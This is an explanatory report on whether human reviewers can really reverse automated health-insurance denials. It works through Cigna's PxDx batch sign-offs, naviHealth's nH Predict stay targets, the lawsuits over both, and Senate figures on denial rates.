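# Human authority to reverse AI-driven insurance denials

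## How coverage denials are made and what power to reverse them requires

Health insurers in the United States check many treatment requests and bills before deciding whether to pay, and software does part of the checking. The software sorts requests, summarizes medical records, recommends decisions and, in some systems, makes them. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey by state regulators in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning for some task.

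A patient can appeal a denial, but a nurse or physician at the insurer may have had the chance to stop it first. Some states now allow only a licensed clinician to issue a denial, and many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials made for clinical reasons. These laws and pledges put a person into the process. Whether that person can change the result depends on what information they can see, how much time they have, how they reach a decision and what happens to them afterwards.

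### From request to decision

A hypothetical stroke patient's physician wants her to spend two weeks in a rehabilitation hospital. Her insurer requires prior authorization, meaning it decides before the care begins whether to pay. Most care does not need prior authorization, according to a survey of health plans by the insurers' trade association, AHIP (2025). Insurers tend to reserve it for services that are expensive or risky, or that doctors use in very different ways. The *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state insurance regulators, gives advanced imaging, specialty drugs and elective surgery as typical examples.

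The doctor's office sends the request with supporting records. The insurer confirms that the patient has current coverage and that the service needs authorization, then compares the request with its clinical guidelines. At this point the question is usually whether the care is medically necessary. Medical necessity is the standard, set by law or by the policy, that care must meet to be covered. NAIC notes that insurers define it differently for the same service, and that some do not give doctors the clinical criteria. A doctor may therefore have to guess which facts about the patient the insurer will consider important.

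The insurer can now approve the two weeks, ask for more documents, approve less than the doctor requested (one week, say) or refuse outright. Partial approvals and outright refusals are both adverse determinations, or denials. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, distinguishes two kinds of denial. Administrative denials occur when the plan does not cover the service, the provider is outside the network or the request is incomplete. The other kind occurs when the care does not meet the medical necessity criteria.

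Software can detect an empty field on a form fairly reliably, and one state told MACPAC that its system issues administrative denials automatically and directs the provider to resubmit. But deciding whether a particular stroke patient could manage at home requires clinical judgement about that person. A nurse may make the first assessment, and insurers also employ or contract physicians, called medical directors, to decide cases that may end in denial.

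Suppose the insurer approves one week. Before the week ends, it reviews the case again to decide whether the stay should continue, which is called concurrent review. After the patient goes home, the hospital submits its bill and the insurer decides whether to pay and how much, which is called claims review or retrospective review. KFF explains that checks of medical necessity before, during and after care are usually called utilization review, though legal definitions vary. If the insurer refuses in advance, the patient may never get the care, while a refusal afterwards leaves somebody with a bill.

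### Three workflows and the reviewer's place in them

How much of this a person sees depends on how the insurer has set up its software. *Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance*, published in November 2024 by the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, describes three arrangements. The Leukemia & Lymphoma Society commissioned the work on behalf of the NAIC's consumer representatives, who bring patients' concerns to insurance regulators. The representatives do not work for the NAIC or speak for it, so their proposals are advocacy and do not bind insurers. NORC reviewed the literature and interviewed seven organizations, only one of which was a health plan. Its workflows illustrate how insurers can use the software but do not show how common each design is.

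In the workflow that NORC labels administrative-only, software gathers documents while a request waits in a queue. It searches the patient's claims history, the benefits, the doctor's submission and the plan's clinical guidance, then compiles what seems relevant into a single report. In every case, a nurse reads the report and decides whether to approve or deny the request.

In the decision-making workflow, software checks each request against criteria that the plan has programmed, immediately approves certain common, low-cost requests, and sends the rest to a nurse. A person completes every denial, though possibly no one ever looks at the approved requests. The health plan executive whom NORC interviewed described a version of this workflow in which software speeds up approvals and any case that might end in denial goes to a clinically trained case manager. That plan also "freezes" its model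 for one or two years while it retrains and tests a new version offline, so that the criteria do not drift while the model is in use with real patients.

With the learning model, the software can approve, deny or escalate a request. The nurse sees only the escalated cases, and the model adjusts its criteria based on the nurse's decisions. If nurses approve nearly every escalated request for some treatment, the model begins to approve such requests without escalating them. NORC warns that the model can also absorb the nurses' biases and mistakes. Because the nurse never sees the cases that the software denies by itself, the nurse can neither stop those denials nor supply the corrections from which the model might learn that they were wrong.

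Most insurers say they do not let software deny care. MACPAC found from public information that most plans allow automated systems only to approve a request or refer it to a human, and the states and plans it interviewed said the same of their own tools. This evidence relies on what users of the tools say about their own practices. MACPAC also found that states know little about how the plans they hire use automation, and it knew of no study comparing rates of denial, or of wrongful denial, with and without automation.

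Even the administrative-only workflow can influence the reviewer's decision, because compiling the report involves choosing what goes into it. NORC presents the workflow as a way to spare the nurse clerical work and leave more time for clinical questions, and it may well do that. But Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that an AI-made summary can give a reviewer an idea of the right answer before the review starts. They want insurers to attest that, for complex requests, a medical professional assesses the case without an AI-curated summary and a recommendation to deny. They accept that this would lose some of the time saved.

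### The demand for reversal "without undue consequences"

NORC's central proposal on oversight is that human reviewers must have the authority and ability to overturn AI decisions "without undue consequences". For this, it says insurers must have safeguards that protect clinical reviewers from retribution and should eliminate financial incentives based solely on the volume of claims processed.

An insurer might retaliate against a reviewer who keeps approving claims the software would deny, by withholding a promotion or ending a contract. Paying reviewers by the file discourages disagreement less directly. Accepting a recommendation usually takes less time than building a case against it, so these reviewers lose a little money each time they disagree, even if nobody at the company minds.

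The wording has gaps. Because it says "solely", it would allow a bonus that combined volume with another measure. It would also allow a bonus for keeping spending down, although NORC objects elsewhere to AI tools that serve financial savings rather than good care. NORC also leaves "undue" undefined. An insurer could presumably still correct a reviewer for careless approvals, but it would be hard to judge cases where the insurer alleged carelessness and the reviewer saw the correction as punishment. The executive summary keeps the demand for authority and ability but unfortunately omits the phrase about consequences, which a requirement of human review can easily neglect.

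### Four conditions for a real power to reverse

NORC's formula covers authority, ability and protection from consequences, but it does not directly address whether the reviewer's judgement is independent. Liu and Liu (2026) address this in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, which is about AI in clinical care rather than insurance. They argue that an institution must specify who reviews an AI-mediated decision and when, what information and scope for independent judgement the reviewer has, and what authority the reviewer has to override a recommendation or reverse a decision. Otherwise, they write, a nominal checkpoint may satisfy procedure without much reducing the algorithm's influence. Their argument is normative and untested, and their list does not mention penalties. Combining it with NORC's formula gives four conditions: formal authority, ability, independent judgement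 and freedom from penalty. Each can fail while the other three hold, as some invented cases show.

A reviewer has formal authority when the insurer's rules and computer system let them replace a denial with an approval. A nurse could lack this authority even if she has the complete file for a back scan, ample time to read it, and managers who welcome objections. Suppose she concludes that the software is wrong to recommend denial. If her login only lets her attach a comment, and no rule sends the case to anyone who could approve it, the denial goes out with her comment in the file.

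The ability to reverse a denial requires access to the file, enough time and the competence to judge the case. According to NAIC, doctors complain of reviewers who have never treated the condition, who come from another specialty or who are not physicians. *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), Stanford Health Policy's summary of research by Mello's team, also lists time and expertise among the things insurers' reviewers may lack. Lacking any one of these requirements is enough to keep a reviewer from reversing a wrong denial. Suppose a medical director has the power to approve a powered wheelchair, and no one would hold it against him. He is sceptical of the software and wants to check its reasoning, but the system shows him only the request form and a diagnosis code. The physiotherapist's assessment, which would have justified approval, is in a database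 he cannot open, so refusal looks correct on the evidence he has.

A hypothetical physician has everything those two lacked: the authority, the whole record, an hour to read it, long experience of the disease, and an employer who does not care which way she decides. She is reviewing a request for an arthritis drug, and her screen opens with a recommendation to deny and a list of reasons. She reads the full record, but she reads it to confirm the list and passes over a note that a cheaper drug has already failed. She denies a request she would have approved if she had started with the record. She did not exercise independent judgement, which means forming a view from the evidence instead of from the system's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient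 Mental Health* reports a related pattern among human auditors, whose scoring shifted after AI recommendations entered their work.

Fear of a penalty can lead a reviewer to deny care that he has correctly judged necessary. For example, a physician might study the file of a man in a nursing facility and decide for himself that the man needs ten more days there. He has the authority to grant them, but he knows that his department ranks reviewers by how often they depart from the software and that it dropped the two lowest-ranked last year, so he signs the denial. Freedom from penalty means that a reviewer's pay, discipline and career do not depend on agreeing with the software or meeting a target for refusals. Mello and colleagues report a worry that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely to cut costs or approvals, but they do not estimate how often this happens.

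At actual insurers, these failures will usually overlap. An hourly quota of files reduces reviewers' ability by limiting their time, and it is also a penalty if the company docks the pay of those who miss it. A tired reviewer who is behind on the quota is also more likely to rely on the recommendation. The result is often nominal review, in which a human formally decides but does not examine the case independently. Nominal review can satisfy a rule that a clinician must make every denial, because such a rule, read narrowly, requires only formal authority.

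The four conditions also do not guarantee a good decision. A reviewer who meets all of them may still refuse care that the patient needs, or may agree with the software because it is right. A low rate of disagreement is therefore weak evidence by itself, because it could reflect either accurate software or reviewers who cannot overrule it. Distinguishing the two requires some knowledge of the reviewers' files, time and incentives.

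### Override, overturn and the patient

NORC uses "override" and "overturn" interchangeably, but they are different events. An override happens within the insurer's process, when a reviewer rejects what the software recommended or decided. An overturn happens on appeal, when the insurer or an outside body reverses a denial the insurer has already issued.

An override and an overturn affect the stroke patient very differently. If the medical director overrides the recommendation to end her stay after one week, she sees only an approval. If he follows it and the denial is later overturned on appeal, she may already have gone home or paid for the bed herself. When software issues denials without prior review, as the learning model can, an appeal may be the first time a person considers the case.

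Overturned denials appear in appeal statistics, but an override may leave no record outside the insurer. A high overturn rate does not measure how often reviewers override the software, though it may suggest that they do so too rarely. The rate may also be high because patients and doctors can submit clinical information on appeal that the first reviewer never had.

A patient cannot override a denial herself and needs a reviewer who has that power and chooses to use it in her case. She or her doctor can, however, start an appeal. In slides presenting its findings to an NAIC working group on 17 November 2024, NORC described human oversight as important but "not a panacea", and called for accessible appeals as a guaranteed right of everyone with health insurance.

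## Cigna's PxDx: physician sign-off on batches of denials

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has used software called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") for more than a decade to screen bills for certain common tests and treatments. A Cigna physician signs each resulting denial, so formally a doctor makes the decision. Former Cigna doctors have said they signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna rejects that account, and patients are suing the company over the practice in two federal courts.

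### From billing code to signed denial

PxDx is part of claims review rather than prior authorization, because it operates after treatment, when the doctor's bill arrives. According to The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, the company uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost services that it considers medically necessary only for specific diagnoses. The software compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on the bill with Cigna's published coverage policies. If the policy for that procedure lists the diagnosis, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the software flags the claim and sends it to a medical director, who signs off on the denial. Cigna then writes to the patient and the doctor. The doctor can resubmit the bill with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal.

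Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for a vitamin D test. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had the test in 2021 because his doctor suspected a deficiency, and it confirmed one. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, according to a March 2023 investigation by the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, even though the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

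A mismatch between codes may mean that a test was unnecessary, that the doctor's office picked the wrong code, or that the reason for the test appears only in the patient's record. A medical director who sees only the codes can confirm that the software compared them correctly but cannot tell which explanation is right.

Accounts differ on what the medical directors saw. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records and used no medical judgement. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the flagged claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in the California lawsuit, Cigna's lawyers said that a medical director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information that came with the claim, and approves the denial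 only if he or she agrees with it. That would give the director real authority to refuse. But the lawyers did not list the patient's medical record, so even on Cigna's account the director appears to work from the bill.

### What an average of 1.2 seconds can show

Internal Cigna documents reviewed by ProPublica show that the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half 40-hour weeks for one doctor. A few medical directors made many of the denials. One denied about 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, and two others denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 over two months early that year.

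The 1.2-second average does not show how long any particular claim took. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or a fifth of a second each, so other claims presumably took longer than the average. The average also does not show how many of the denials were wrong. If the codes were accurate and the policy excluded the service, a longer review of the same codes would not have changed the decision.

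The total, however, limits how much individual review the doctors could have done. Cigna's own records show that it allotted four minutes to a prior authorization request in early 2022. If a proper review of a claim takes that long, the doctors could have reviewed 1,500 of the claims (0.5%) in 100 hours, with no time left for the rest. If the true average time spent per claim were ten times as long, they could have reviewed 5%.

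Cigna's lawyers dispute the 1.2-second figure. They wrote in 2025 that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the parties exchange evidence, would show that it was inaccurate, but they did not offer another number.

### Cigna's defence

In a July press release responding to the reporting, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that speeds payment to physicians for common, relatively low-cost services. It said that patients do not lose care because they have already been treated, and that most pay nothing extra because providers in Cigna's network should not bill them for denied claims. Cigna also said that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of its claims and that Medicare and other insurers use similar checks.

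The Cigna Group adds that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that PxDx checks, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny the rest. It says that savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs and do not increase its own profit. It also argues that its process is more generous than Medicare's, where a coding mismatch leads to an administrative denial that the physician cannot discuss with another doctor. Cigna's medical directors review the mismatches and are available to talk with the treating physician.

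Cigna is probably right that PxDx is not AI, since nobody has described any part of it that learns from data. Its claim that PxDx is not an algorithm is harder to accept, because a fixed rule for comparing codes is an algorithm in ordinary computing usage. Either way, a doctor can approve a lookup table's output without reading it, just as easily as a neural network's. In its reply to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

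The claim that PxDx speeds payment is plausible for bills with matching codes, but it doesn't explain why Cigna expanded the list. ProPublica found that in 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without review. Adding the test to PxDx could hardly have made payment faster, but company officials estimated that it would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it.

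The saving works out at about $135 per denial. Former executives said an individually reviewed denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Reviewing each nerve test properly would therefore have cost Cigna more than it saved, so the scheme made financial sense only if physicians spent very little time on each denial. Muney defended the practice, saying that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that manual review would be inefficient and require many more medical directors.

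The 94% figure counts claims that Cigna pays without involving a medical director, so it doesn't show how often directors disagree with the software. Measuring that would require the number of flagged claims they approved, which Cigna's published list of facts does not include. Cigna's lawyers say that medical directors can and would overturn a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the service was necessary. But according to one internal document, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

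### How Cigna measured its medical directors

Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, ProPublica reported. The company also timed slower, individual reviews. Debby Day, a Cigna medical director from 2005 to 2022, decided cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about, including requests for surgery and expensive drugs. Her cases did not go through PxDx, but her account is the most detailed available of what could happen to a Cigna reviewer who worked slowly.

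*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported that Cigna gave each type of case a "handle time", which in early 2022 was four minutes for a prior authorization and four and a half for a decision about hospital discharge. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took, but Day and others understood them as maximums.

Cigna scored more than 70 of its doctors in a spreadsheet it shared with them. It would not explain the calculation, so the reporters worked out a formula that multiplies the number of cases of each type by its handle time, adds up the results and divides by the hours the doctor worked. This reproduced 87% of the scores exactly and all but one of the rest to within one or two percentage points. Under the formula, a doctor who worked 160 hours in a month and handled only four-minute cases would need to decide 1,680 of them to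 score 70%. That allows a little under six minutes per case, including any time spent reading studies or correcting a nurse's mistakes.

Day spent longer than that. In one file, she said, a nurse had entered a mother as the patient instead of her newborn. In another, the nurse had recommended denying a scan after recording the wrong body part. In October 2020 Cigna put Day on a performance improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, and warned that she could lose her job if she failed. She appealed to human resources without success. She also asked how often medical directors' decisions were overturned on appeal, but she said nobody would tell her.

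Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said the plan was meant to help her meet basic standards. It said it expects independent reviews, does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, and used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing. It also said the reporters' copy was inaccurate, without saying how, and that it was reassessing the spreadsheet's use. Cigna first said it did not use the spreadsheet to evaluate medical directors, but later said managers might consult the score when a doctor was far out of line with peers. Day's improvement plan, which set a numerical target, is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement.

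Cigna denied that pay was linked to denials or handle times. But Day's manager had written in 2019 that transaction volume was one of the factors used to set raises, bonuses and stock awards. Both statements could be literally true, because volume is neither a count of denials nor a handle time. NORC's proposal would not have covered this arrangement, because it was limited to pay based solely on volume.

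Whether pressure to work fast is also pressure to deny is less clear. Cigna argued that approving everything would be quicker, because a denial requires a closer look at the evidence, a letter and sometimes a phone call to the treating doctor. Day and another former medical director said denials were quicker, because nurses had already written the wording and a doctor could paste it in and move on, which they called "click and close". Which side is right probably depends on what the nurse has prepared. When a file arrives with a finished denial, as Day said hers often did, a doctor in a hurry has a reason to accept it.

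This kind of review does not require software. In 2018 CNN reported that a former medical director at Aetna, another large insurer, had testified that he decided cases without reading patients' records and relied on information from nurses. Lack of time may not have been the main obstacle to reading records at Aetna. ProPublica cites testimony from a court case involving the company that one medical director could rule on 10,000 cases a year. In a 2,000-hour working year, that is 12 minutes per case, 600 times the average reported for PxDx.

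### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

The first reports on PxDx prompted inquiries by a congressional committee and the Labor Department. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that if medical directors were rubber-stamping the software's output, they would struggle to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible. The regulator was responding to a reporter's description and had not investigated.

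Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that PxDx denied six plaintiffs' claims without real involvement by a doctor. The plaintiffs sought payment of the benefits and enforcement of two duties. The first came from their plan documents, which they said promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. ERISA, the federal law on employer benefit plans, requires the administrator to follow the plan. The second came from California law, which allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request as medically unnecessary. That provision predates the state's 2024 statute on AI in coverage decisions.

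Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. In deciding such a request, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on the motion in March 2025, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

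Cigna argued that because doctors used the software, a medical director had made each decision, as the plans required. Drozd held that the plans' plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that Cigna's reading would be an abuse of discretion even under the most deferential standard. He also rejected a similar argument about the California statute, writing that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. The ruling left open the factual question of whether Cigna's doctors did more than push a button.

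Drozd ruled for Cigna on other parts of the case. He dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the services. Three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, also lost their claims about the use of PxDx. On those claims, Drozd considered evidence as well as the allegations. A Cigna medical officer had declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three patients' claims had no such letters. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence, so Drozd found that PxDx had not reviewed their claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a wider problem, because insurers sometimes deny that an algorithm handled a plaintiff's claim and the patient may struggle to prove otherwise.

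That left three plaintiffs. Samantha Dababneh and Abdulhussein Abbas could pursue both the ERISA claim about plan terms and the California claim. Randall Rentsch kept only the ERISA claim, because he had sued too late under state law. Drozd let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, but they chose to go ahead with the remaining claims. If they win on the ERISA claim, the court could order Cigna to change how it handles insurance claims, which would affect far more patients than paying a few old bills.

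A second proposed class action, Snyder v. Cigna, makes similar allegations under ERISA and state unfair-competition law. The plaintiffs filed it in Connecticut in November 2023, and Cigna asked the court to dismiss it too in March 2024, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The two cases remain separate, but the lawyers have agreed to use the same document searches for both and question Cigna's witnesses only once.

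By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the California case. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) names only two plaintiffs, Dababneh and Rentsch. In that filing the two sides asked the judge to let them question Cigna's last corporate witness in mid-October. They also proposed that the plaintiffs apply on 29 October to represent a class of patients, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. The court had already scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

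## naviHealth's nH Predict: staff and the predicted length of stay

UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Its subsidiary naviHealth runs the tool and manages this care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide US Medicare benefits under federal contract. Unlike Cigna's PxDx, nH Predict is used while patients are still receiving care, so a wrong decision can send them home before they can manage there.

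The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth expected its staff to keep patients' stays within a narrow margin of the predicted length, and that staff who missed this target risked discipline. UnitedHealth denies disciplining staff for departing from the prediction. Patients and their families are suing the company in federal court in Minnesota (Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group).

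### From past patients to a review date

According to STAT, nH Predict takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function and searches a database for similar people. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026), Wendell Potter, a former health insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, writes that the database covers about six million patients. Much of his account relies on STAT.

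UnitedHealth Group's lawyers described the model in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in February. They wrote that nH Predict uses data only from stays in skilled nursing facilities, the nursing homes that provide daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation. Besides the length of stay, the model estimates how much function the patient may regain, how intensive the therapy will be, how much help the patient will need at home and the risk of a return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went after leaving the facility.

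This kind of estimate is based on what happened to other patients. Some patients with the same diagnosis and age will need longer than the typical stay, perhaps because a wound became infected or a spouse at home fell ill. Some past stays may also have ended because an insurer stopped paying. If the database includes many such stays, the model will treat them as ordinary recoveries.

Suppose a woman with a broken hip enters a nursing home and nH Predict estimates that she will stay 16.6 days. A naviHealth care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to start planning her discharge, for instance by ordering a walking frame or arranging help at home. UnitedHealth's lawyers say that coordinators also use the estimate to help decide when to review whether she still needs nursing-home care, though their clinical judgement determines the schedule.

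On the review date, the coordinator collects records from the nursing home and can then authorize more days or refer the case to a medical director. If the medical director finds that the patient no longer meets Medicare's criteria, coverage ends and the nursing home gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. The patient receives a detailed explanation only if she appeals.

Even on UnitedHealth's account, the estimate influences when someone asks whether the stay should end. That need not harm the patient, because the coordinator can look at the records and approve another week. But it makes the coordinator's freedom to do so important.

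### Who can approve and who can deny

naviHealth employs about 2,300 clinicians, according to the February filing. About 2,000 are care coordinators, with roughly 1,500 working on continued stays and 460 on prior authorization. They may approve care but may not deny it. About 122 medical directors decide any case that might end in a denial for lack of medical necessity.

This arrangement resembles the workflow that the health plan executive described to NORC, except that at naviHealth people also make the approvals. In theory, coordinators have considerable power to depart from the software. A coordinator who thinks the woman with the broken hip needs 25 days can authorize them without asking a physician.

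UnitedHealth would probably not call that an override, because it says nH Predict does not recommend denials. In practice the effect is similar, since a person has chosen a later discharge date than the software estimated and the patient stays in the facility.

There are about 12 continued-stay coordinators for every medical director, and some of the directors' time presumably goes to prior authorization. The ratio alone does not show how long a director spends on each case, because that would also depend on how many cases the coordinators refer. UnitedHealth's filing gives neither figure.

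### The 3% and 1% targets

STAT reported that naviHealth initially wanted stays to fall within 3% of nH Predict's estimate, and tightened the margin to 1% for 2023. Potter, citing STAT's reporting on internal documents, writes that staff who missed the 1% target risked discipline regardless of what the patient's doctor said.

In *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the plaintiffs make the stronger allegation that UnitedHealth does not permit employees to deviate from nH Predict and disciplines or dismisses those who do. They also allege that naviHealth evaluates care coordinators directly on their adherence to the algorithm's output. The lawsuit is continuing, and the plaintiffs filed the motion to obtain records that might prove these allegations.

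For a 16.6-day estimate, a 1% margin is about four hours and a 3% margin is about 12 hours. Nursing homes and insurers generally count coverage in whole days. A 17-day stay would be 2.4% over the estimate, which would meet the older 3% target but miss the newer 1% target. A 16-day stay would miss both. If naviHealth had applied the 1% target to each stay, no coordinator could have met it for this patient.

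The target therefore seems more likely to have applied to an average, though neither Potter's account nor the plaintiffs' motion settles the point. An average would let a coordinator exceed the estimate for one patient and make up the difference with shorter stays for others. Suppose she handles 50 stays, each with an estimate of 16.6 days, for a total of 830. A 3% margin allows her about 25 extra days in total, while a 1% margin allows about eight. Under the 1% margin, one patient who needed nine more days would put her over the limit unless another patient left early.

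Chance would also make a 1% average hard to meet. Suppose the estimates are right on average, but individual stays typically differ from them by eight days (the standard deviation). Over 50 independent stays, the average would still typically miss by about 1.1 days, or 7%. Reducing that to 1% would take more than 2,300 stays. A coordinator with a smaller caseload could do everything correctly and still fail, so the reliable way to meet the target would be to bring individual stays closer to their estimates.

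The calculation would be much easier on staff if naviHealth averaged stays across a region or the whole company. Random differences between actual and predicted stays would mostly cancel out, and managers could investigate a large gap to see whether the model was wrong. But it would make little sense to discipline one coordinator for the result. The effect on staff depends on whose stays naviHealth averaged and whether it also counted shorter stays as misses.

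### How a target for coordinators could affect medical directors

UnitedHealth argues that the coordinators' performance measures are irrelevant to the case because coordinators cannot deny care. Its lawyers wrote that evidence about how naviHealth evaluates coordinators could not show that medical directors relied on nH Predict. The argument is reasonable if the only question is what the directors looked at, but it ignores the coordinators' power to approve care.

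A coordinator worried about a target has two official choices when the predicted date arrives. She can authorize more days, which may count against her, or refer the patient to a medical director, who then makes the decision. If the director denies coverage, the stay will end closer to the estimate. The target can lead to this result by making her slightly less willing to approve the extra days herself, even if she doesn't believe the patient should leave.

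As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 patients reach their predicted discharge dates and 40 of them still qualify for nursing-home care. Without a target, the coordinators approve 30 of those 40 and refer the ten they are unsure about to medical directors. The medical directors wrongly deny one in ten of the qualifying patients they see, so one patient wrongly loses coverage.

With a target, the coordinators refer all 40. If the directors make mistakes at the same rate, four patients wrongly lose coverage, even though no director has looked at nH Predict or become less careful. The 30 additional cases should be easier, so the directors might make fewer mistakes on them, but they would also have four times as many of these files to read.

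The coordinator also collects the records the director relies on. A coordinator under pressure could leave out a therapist's warning or fail to follow up with the nursing home about a missing note, and a denial would then look correct to the director. A director with time to call the nursing home or read the full chart could find what was missing.

Some stays might end without a director's review. Coordinators talk to families and nursing homes throughout the stay and help plan the discharge. This can be useful to a patient who wants to go home and needs a ramp installed first. But a coordinator with a target could press a reluctant family to accept an earlier date. If the family agreed, naviHealth would record a discharge and issue no denial for a physician to review or the patient to appeal.

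None of this proves that naviHealth's targets caused wrongful denials. A medical director could offset the pressure from the targets by approving most of the cases that coordinators referred, and coordinators could ignore a target that managers seldom enforced. Testing for that effect would require comparing referrals, approvals and early discharges before and after naviHealth introduced the target, adjusting for changes in the patients.

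### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a guide that helps patients, families and staff plan for care. In the February filing, its lawyers wrote that naviHealth does not use the tool or its reports to deny care. They said that only medical directors can deny care, and that they decide by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient "without relying on nH Predict". New directors receive eight to twelve weeks of training, which includes work on those criteria under a specialist in each type of facility.

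In September, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) also denied the complaint's whole paragraph alleging that employees may not deviate from nH Predict and face discipline if they do. The denial is not evidence either way, but it means the plaintiffs will have to prove the allegation.

UnitedHealth's description of the two tiers rests mainly on written declarations by people speaking for the company. These declarations are evidence, but in August the company said that nobody had yet taken a fact deposition, so the plaintiffs had not had a chance to question a coordinator under oath about what happened when her patients stayed too long.

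UnitedHealth's lawyers also wrote in the filing that medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny care at the prior authorization stage, and that coordinators have not used it for any aspect of prior authorization since May 2023. The second statement implies that coordinators did use it in some way before then, but it does not show that they used it to deny care, which they had no power to do.

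UnitedHealth offered to produce documents showing that it does not base medical directors' pay on the number or percentage of requests they approve or deny. Those documents would not show whether a measure of length of stay affected anyone's bonus, and they would not cover the coordinators, whom the reported target seems most likely to have affected.

### Denial rates at three insurers

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations studied denials of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) at the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers: UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. *Refusal of Recovery*, published by the subcommittee's majority staff in October 2024, found that UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities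 was about nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019.

In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each denied prior authorization requests for post-acute care at about three times their overall denial rate. Humana's ratio was more than 16 to one. An insurer that approves nearly everything else will have a high ratio, so these ratios alone don't show how the insurers' post-acute denial rates compare. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with complex needs, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022.

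CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, but the company subjected 57.5% more post-acute requests to prior authorization in 2022 than in 2019, while its Medicare Advantage enrolment grew by about 40%. At a stable denial rate, more requests produce more denials, even if reviewers become no stricter.

The plaintiffs in Lokken say the Senate figures confirm that UnitedHealthcare's denials more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing is consistent with this, since naviHealth began work for the insurer on 1 July 2019, but the figures are weak evidence that naviHealth or nH Predict caused the increase. The 2019 figure already includes six months of naviHealth's work, and the denial rate rose by only about two percentage points in 2020, naviHealth's first full year with the insurer. Most of the increase came in the following two years, after a UnitedHealth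 subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020.

The pandemic disrupted hospitals and nursing homes throughout this period, which could have hidden an early effect or produced a later one. UnitedHealth's lawyers also point out that the subcommittee discussed other software, including a tool for automatic authorization and a proposed model to flag likely appeals. Any of these changes, or new instructions to reviewers, could have contributed to the increase.

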